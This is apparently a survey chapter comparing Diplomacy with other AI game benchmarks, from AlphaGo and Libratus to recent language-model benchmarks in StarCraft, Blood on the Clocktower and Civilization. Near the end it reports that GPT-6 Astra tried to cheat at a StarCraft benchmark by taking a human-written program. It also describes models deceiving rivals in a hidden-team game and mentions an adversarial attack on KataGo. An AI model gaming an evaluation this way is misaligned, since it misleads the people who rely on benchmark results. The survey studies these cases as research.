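Go players usually have a few hundred legal moves per turn, and a typical game lasts about 150 turns. With 250 choices per turn, there are 250^150, or about 10^360, possible games. Judging who is ahead is also hard, because a stone's value may depend on much later fights elsewhere on the board.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, using a policy network and a value network. Before each move, its search repeatedly followed a promising line of play, evaluated a new position at the end, and used the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. The policy network then learned to predict the moves the search preferred, and the value network learned to predict who won. Better networks improved the search, which produced better training examples.

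Much of this carried over to Diplomacy. Anthony and colleagues say that successes in two-player board games motivated their cycle of searching, playing and retraining. But they had to replace the tree search used in Go, because Diplomacy players all move at the same time instead of taking turns.

The guessing game over two supply centres is worth 2/3 to the attacker, but a search that treats the moves as sequential gives a different value. If the attacker moves first, the defender sees the attack and blocks it, so the value is 0. If the defender moves first, its best move is to guard the richer centre, and the attacker takes the poorer one for a gain of 1. Searching further ahead would not correct either mistake, because both come from assuming that one player sees the other's choice.

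Even with simultaneous moves handled correctly, self-play in Diplomacy would lack the guarantee it has in a two-player zero-sum game. Go programs don't fully live up to that guarantee in practice either. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by steering it into unusual positions that it misjudged, and an amateur later learned to beat it the same way. Go remains useful for studying how a superhuman program can fail, although people can no longer compete with the best programs in ordinary play.

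### Poker: many players, but no alliances

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards. Before any shared cards appear, the opponent could hold any of 1,225 pairs. A player who bet heavily only with strong cards would reveal that strength, so good players sometimes bluff and must do so unpredictably.

Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals at two-player, no-limit poker in 2017. It relied on counterfactual regret minimisation, which applies regret matching separately to every decision a player might face. The method weights each regret by the probability that the cards and the other player's choices lead to that decision. In two-player poker, the average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium.

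Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, although it had no guarantee of safety against five opponents. Its success shows that self-play can work in games with more than two players.

Anthony and colleagues argue that six-player poker is a weaker test of many-player interaction than it seems, because players often fold early until only two remain. Most of a hand may therefore be a two-player contest for the pot. In Diplomacy, two-player situations are rare, and a player who is losing can still decide who wins.

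Poker also prohibits collusion. Suppose three players, A, B and C, each put 1 into every pot, with no later bets counted for simplicity. If each wins a third of the pots, everyone averages 0. If A and B instead tell each other their cards and use this to force C out of half the pots C would have won, C wins only one pot in six and averages 3/6 − 1 = −1/2 per pot, while A and B average 1/4 each. Alliances would therefore be profitable in poker too if the rules allowed them, and Pluribus's success does not show how well its method would handle them.

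Regret matching carried over from poker to Diplomacy, where SearchBot used it to find an approximate equilibrium for each turn. Poker programs also simplify the game by grouping similar hands and considering only some bet sizes, since a bet of 510 chips usually has much the same effect as one of 500. These simplifications are harder to transfer because Diplomacy orders that look almost the same can have very different effects. For example, support for an army's move to Burgundy has no effect if the army is ordered to Picardy instead.

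### StarCraft II: league training

StarCraft II players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units. AlphaStar had to control many units at once and plan an economy whose benefits might take ten minutes to appear. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8 percent of ranked human players.

AlphaStar chose each action in parts, such as the type of command, the units to receive it and the target. DipNet handles Diplomacy's large action space in a similar way. Anthony and colleagues suggest that their search method could also suit StarCraft and Dota 2, because players in those games control several units whose actions a program can choose separately.

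A second difficulty was that strategies could beat one another in a circle. Suppose an early attack beats rapid expansion, rapid expansion beats heavy defence, and heavy defence beats an early attack, each 80 percent of the time. A program that trains only against its latest version may keep switching from one strategy to the next. A player who chooses each strategy a third of the time wins half the games against any of them.

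DeepMind's answer was to train a league of programs. The main agents trained against themselves, past versions and the other members of the league, and they played more often against opponents that beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses. Some targeted the current main agents, and others looked for strategies that beat the whole league. When an exploiter found a weakness, the main agents had to learn to correct it.

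FPPI-2, the program by Anthony and colleagues that did best against other trained programs, uses part of this idea when it searches for good replies to past versions. The researchers also borrowed a test from StarCraft research to check whether newer versions were only cycling through strategies without improving. Each imaginary player chose one saved version of a program to play for it, and the researchers calculated an approximate equilibrium of those choices. The equilibrium consisted mostly of recent versions, which suggests steady improvement.

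A league is harder to interpret when the game has seven players. In StarCraft, fixing a weakness that an exploiter has found usually makes a program safer against everyone. A Diplomacy program that keeps meeting treacherous partners might learn to refuse all unfamiliar offers, which would protect it from exploiters but could make it a poor partner for people who intend to cooperate. Adding opponents to the league would help only if some of them played like those the program will later face.

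AlphaStar also used human games, both to start its training and to discourage it from straying too far from human play. In StarCraft, this mainly helped it find strategies it might not have discovered alone. Diplodocus used human play for that purpose too, but it also needed a model of when people would help or attack it. OpenAI's Dota 2 program played with four partners against five opponents, but the teams were fixed, so it didn't need to decide whom to trust.

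### Hanabi: signals between partners

Paquette and colleagues call Hanabi the benchmark most similar to no-press Diplomacy. Hanabi players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to play cards in the right order, and can spend a token to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a particular colour or number. There are too few tokens to describe every card, so players use conventions that make a hint mean more than it literally states.

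Suppose one pair of programs learns that a hint about a single card means "play it now", while another pair learns that it means "keep it". Either convention can work, but if a program from the first pair hints to one from the second, the partner keeps a card it should have played. For this reason, programs trained separately by self-play often do very well with their own partners but badly with one another's. The two separate runs of DORA had a similar problem in Diplomacy.

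Hanabi isolates the problem of understanding a partner, because all players receive the same score and have no reason to doubt the motive behind a hint. In Diplomacy, a player who understands a signal must also judge whether its sender is sincere. Zijlstra correctly recognised Diplodocus's unnecessary supports as a conventional offer of friendship, but Diplodocus used the opening he left to attack him.

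Methods for finding conventions that suit human partners can transfer between Hanabi and Diplomacy, as the human-regularised search described earlier did. But a Diplomacy program that learned to follow every clear signal, as a Hanabi program safely can, would be easy to betray.

### Was Diplomacy the first benchmark of its kind?

Diplomacy is the only game in the table that lets players choose and abandon allies during play. Paquette and colleagues had this difference in mind when they called it the first benchmark to meet several conditions at once: it is non-cooperative and multi-agent, its environment is rich, and its sequential social dilemmas are complex. Whether that claim is true depends on how strictly we read each of its conditions.

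Kraus and Lehmann's program Diplomat was negotiating in the 1980s, so "first" can't refer to using Diplomacy in AI research. DAIDE let different programs compete from the early 2000s, and DipGame and BANDANA followed. An international competition for negotiating agents also included Diplomacy before 2019. Paquette and colleagues themselves cite several earlier programs, including one that learned patterns from self-play instead of following only hand-written rules.

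The case for a new contribution is stronger when the work is described as a benchmark. A benchmark needs a common task and a way to compare results. DAIDE already provided both, and Paquette and colleagues made their game engine compatible with it so that DipNet could play the older programs. They added a large collection of human games, a modern learning program as a baseline, and measurements of prediction and cooperation. Researchers had to request access to the games and sign a confidentiality agreement.

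The terms "non-cooperative" and "multi-agent" don't identify anything unique to Diplomacy, since both also apply to Go and poker. "Non-cooperative" excludes Hanabi, where all players share a goal, and "multi-agent" excludes ordinary Atari but includes two-player games.

The phrase "sequential social dilemmas" is harder to apply to Diplomacy. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues built two non-cooperative, multi-agent environments for studying such dilemmas, Gathering and Wolfpack, and measured their payoffs. Paquette and colleagues argue instead from the choices Diplomacy players face, such as whether to help another player now and whether they will need that player later. This argument makes a dilemma plausible for some pairs of players, but not for all seven together.

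Only the terms "complex" and "rich environment" then separate Diplomacy from the earlier games. The contrast is reasonable, since Gathering and Wolfpack are far simpler, but neither term has an agreed threshold. Elsewhere in their introduction, Paquette and colleagues write more cautiously that Diplomacy is "one of the first" games of this kind to have a rich environment.

A more defensible claim would be that their work was the first to train a neural network on a large collection of human games in which players have to form and break alliances. This would also fit their experiments better, because they justify the original claim partly by players' reliance on negotiation, but removed the messages from their data and tested only no-press play.

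### Language models return to StarCraft

StarCraft is still not easy for general language models, despite AlphaStar's success. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, the older version of the game. The model starts with a basic program that only mines resources. It can compile its code, play practice matches and study the results, but has no internet access.

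Each model does this five times. Every finished program then plays 13 opponents, ten competitive programs written by people and three simple demonstration programs. It plays each opponent six times on each of three maps, so a model's score is based on 5 × 13 × 6 × 3 = 1,170 games.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest score among the nine models tested in October 2026, but it won only about 19 of its 270 games (7 percent) against the three strongest human-written programs. Models that practised more against strong opponents tended to do better, even though their programs lost many of those practice games. The one-hour limit also put the models at a disadvantage, since the human authors had much longer to improve their programs.

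The scores correlated only weakly (0.26) with a general index of model ability, but they did correlate with results in olympiad programming. This benchmark therefore tests whether a model can write, test and improve a program under a deadline. In a Diplomacy harness, the model makes each decision itself, and its score is little evidence of programming ability.

McPheeters's earlier *StarSkirmish Bench* (2026) included matches between the models' programs and calculated Elo ratings from all the games. The newer version uses win rates against a fixed set of opponents, so adding another model doesn't affect existing scores. This works well for two-player matches but would be risky in Diplomacy. A fixed set of opponents would also keep the customs for making alliances fixed, and a model might do well only because its habits suited those customs.

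Language models also played StarCraft directly in Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, giving commands during 171 live matches. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, won all 18 of its games, but Swerdlow judged that none of the models played above beginner level. Older models in particular played as if the game would pause for them, and lost units while they were reasoning. In one 43-minute game, Grok 4.6 issued only six batches of commands and never built a fighting unit.

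Some OpenAI models divided the work among several subagents, with one managing the economy, another producing units and a third controlling the army. These subagents seldom communicated, and they coordinated poorly even though they shared a goal. The army agent often sent new units into battle one at a time, apparently with no information about the larger force the others were preparing. Diplomacy players also need to combine forces. They have time to discuss it, but they must also consider whether their partners want the plan to work.

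A model may also get a strong result by using someone else's work. *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to gain an advantage by taking a human-written program. Turning off internet access, as McPheeters did, makes such copying harder. In Diplomacy, a model could still copy openings or another program's orders, but there is no complete strategy to copy that would work in every game against unfamiliar partners.

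### Hidden teams in Blood on the Clocktower

Blood on the Clocktower, a game with secret good and evil teams, is closer to full-press Diplomacy because players must persuade one another. Every player has a special role, and some of the information that good players receive is false.

Patel ranked models using 386 games in which copies of one model played the entire good team and copies of another played the entire evil team. GPT-6 Astra was about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released seven months earlier. That lead corresponds to winning about 92 percent of games between the two.

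In one game, the Demon, the leader of Astra's evil team, pretended to be the Investigator, a good role that receives information about evil players. An evil teammate suggested that the Demon accuse him, because his team could still use his power after he died. The good players executed him, and one of them used a special ability to confirm that he had been evil. They then trusted the Demon because its accusation had been true. The plan required Astra's team to predict what evidence the good players would find and how they would interpret it.

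According to Blanco's summary of Patel's results, *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (2026), OpenAI's advantage came from playing the good side, where its models were more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were almost equal when they played the evil side, so skill at deception was apparently not what put Astra ahead.

Clocktower tests reasoning about hidden identities more thoroughly than Diplomacy does. Diplomacy players know which power each unit belongs to and that everyone wants to win, so they have to judge what a player will do next, not which side the player was secretly assigned to. But Clocktower's teams are fixed, and Patel uses identical models within each team, which removes much of the difficulty of understanding an unfamiliar partner.

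*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for Avalon, another game with secret teams. The agent uses a probability model to work out who is likely to be on which side and a language model to handle the conversation. It won 67 percent of its games in a controlled study with human players. Cicero also separates planning from writing messages, so neither program has to rely on fluent text alone to judge other players.

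More conversation doesn't always help agents play better. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes experiments by Huang and Xiao with language models playing Mafia, a game in which a group tries to find hidden enemies. When everyone made statements at the same time, the agents identified enemies better than silent agents did in all nine group sizes and compositions tested, from 8 to 46 players. Taking turns to speak removed most of this advantage. At 70 players, agents that read eight statements a day did worse than silent ones.

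Agents also did worse with strategy notes accumulated over sixty generations than with no notes. These results come from a different game, but they are a reason to report exactly how a Diplomacy harness handles messages and memory, since two harnesses that both allow "negotiation" may give very different results.

Google has also added Werewolf, a close relative of Mafia, to its public competition between models. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes Werewolf as the competition's first team game played entirely in natural language. This makes it a purer test of conversation than Diplomacy, where a player can make up for poor negotiation with good tactics.

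### Civilization and the long game

Civilization is closer to Diplomacy because it has several rivals who can change their relationships. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in eight-player games of Civilization V. Players explore a map, build cities and develop technology over hundreds of turns. They can win by conquest, science, culture or diplomacy, whereas a Diplomacy player wins only by capturing supply centres.

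In CivBench, the models chose general strategies while the game's built-in AI moved the units. A model could, for example, put more weight on attack or expansion and adjust its attitude to each rival. This reduces the risk that poor tactics will hide good planning. But the models influenced diplomacy through numerical settings and did not write messages, so the benchmark does not test persuasion.

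Across 307 games, no model consistently did better than the built-in strategy module. That module had an Elo rating of 1,500, and the best model setup 1,503. A weakened version that chose technologies and policies at random had 1,339, so the models' decisions mattered. The models were older than those in the latest StarCraft and Clocktower tests.

The best way to present information also varied by model. Chen and colleagues compared a standard report with a weaker language model's summary of the military, economic and diplomatic situation. The summaries raised Kimi-K2.5's rating by 67 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 99, so how the two models compare depends on which format is used.

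CivBench offers a possible solution to the shortage of games, which also affects Diplomacy research. Chen and colleagues trained a network to estimate every player's chance of winning on each turn, which gives much more information per game than the final winner alone. However, the estimates can miss a late change, and in about a quarter of games the eventual winner did not have the best overall estimate. The researchers corrected the standings in those cases. A Diplomacy version would need similar care, since a player who looks safe may lose several centres when a single alliance breaks.

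*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes a long game in which an AI agent built a dominant trade network, had alliances on every border and was close to a diplomatic victory. For about a hundred turns, the agent failed to notice that French culture was spreading through every city on the map. When it recognised the danger, it destroyed Toulouse with nuclear weapons, but France still won.

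One game can't show how often this happens. But the agent's mistake is easier to make in Civilization than in Diplomacy, where every player can count the supply centres and see how close a rival is to 18. In Civilization, a player can keep every ally and still lose because a threat developed slowly somewhere else.
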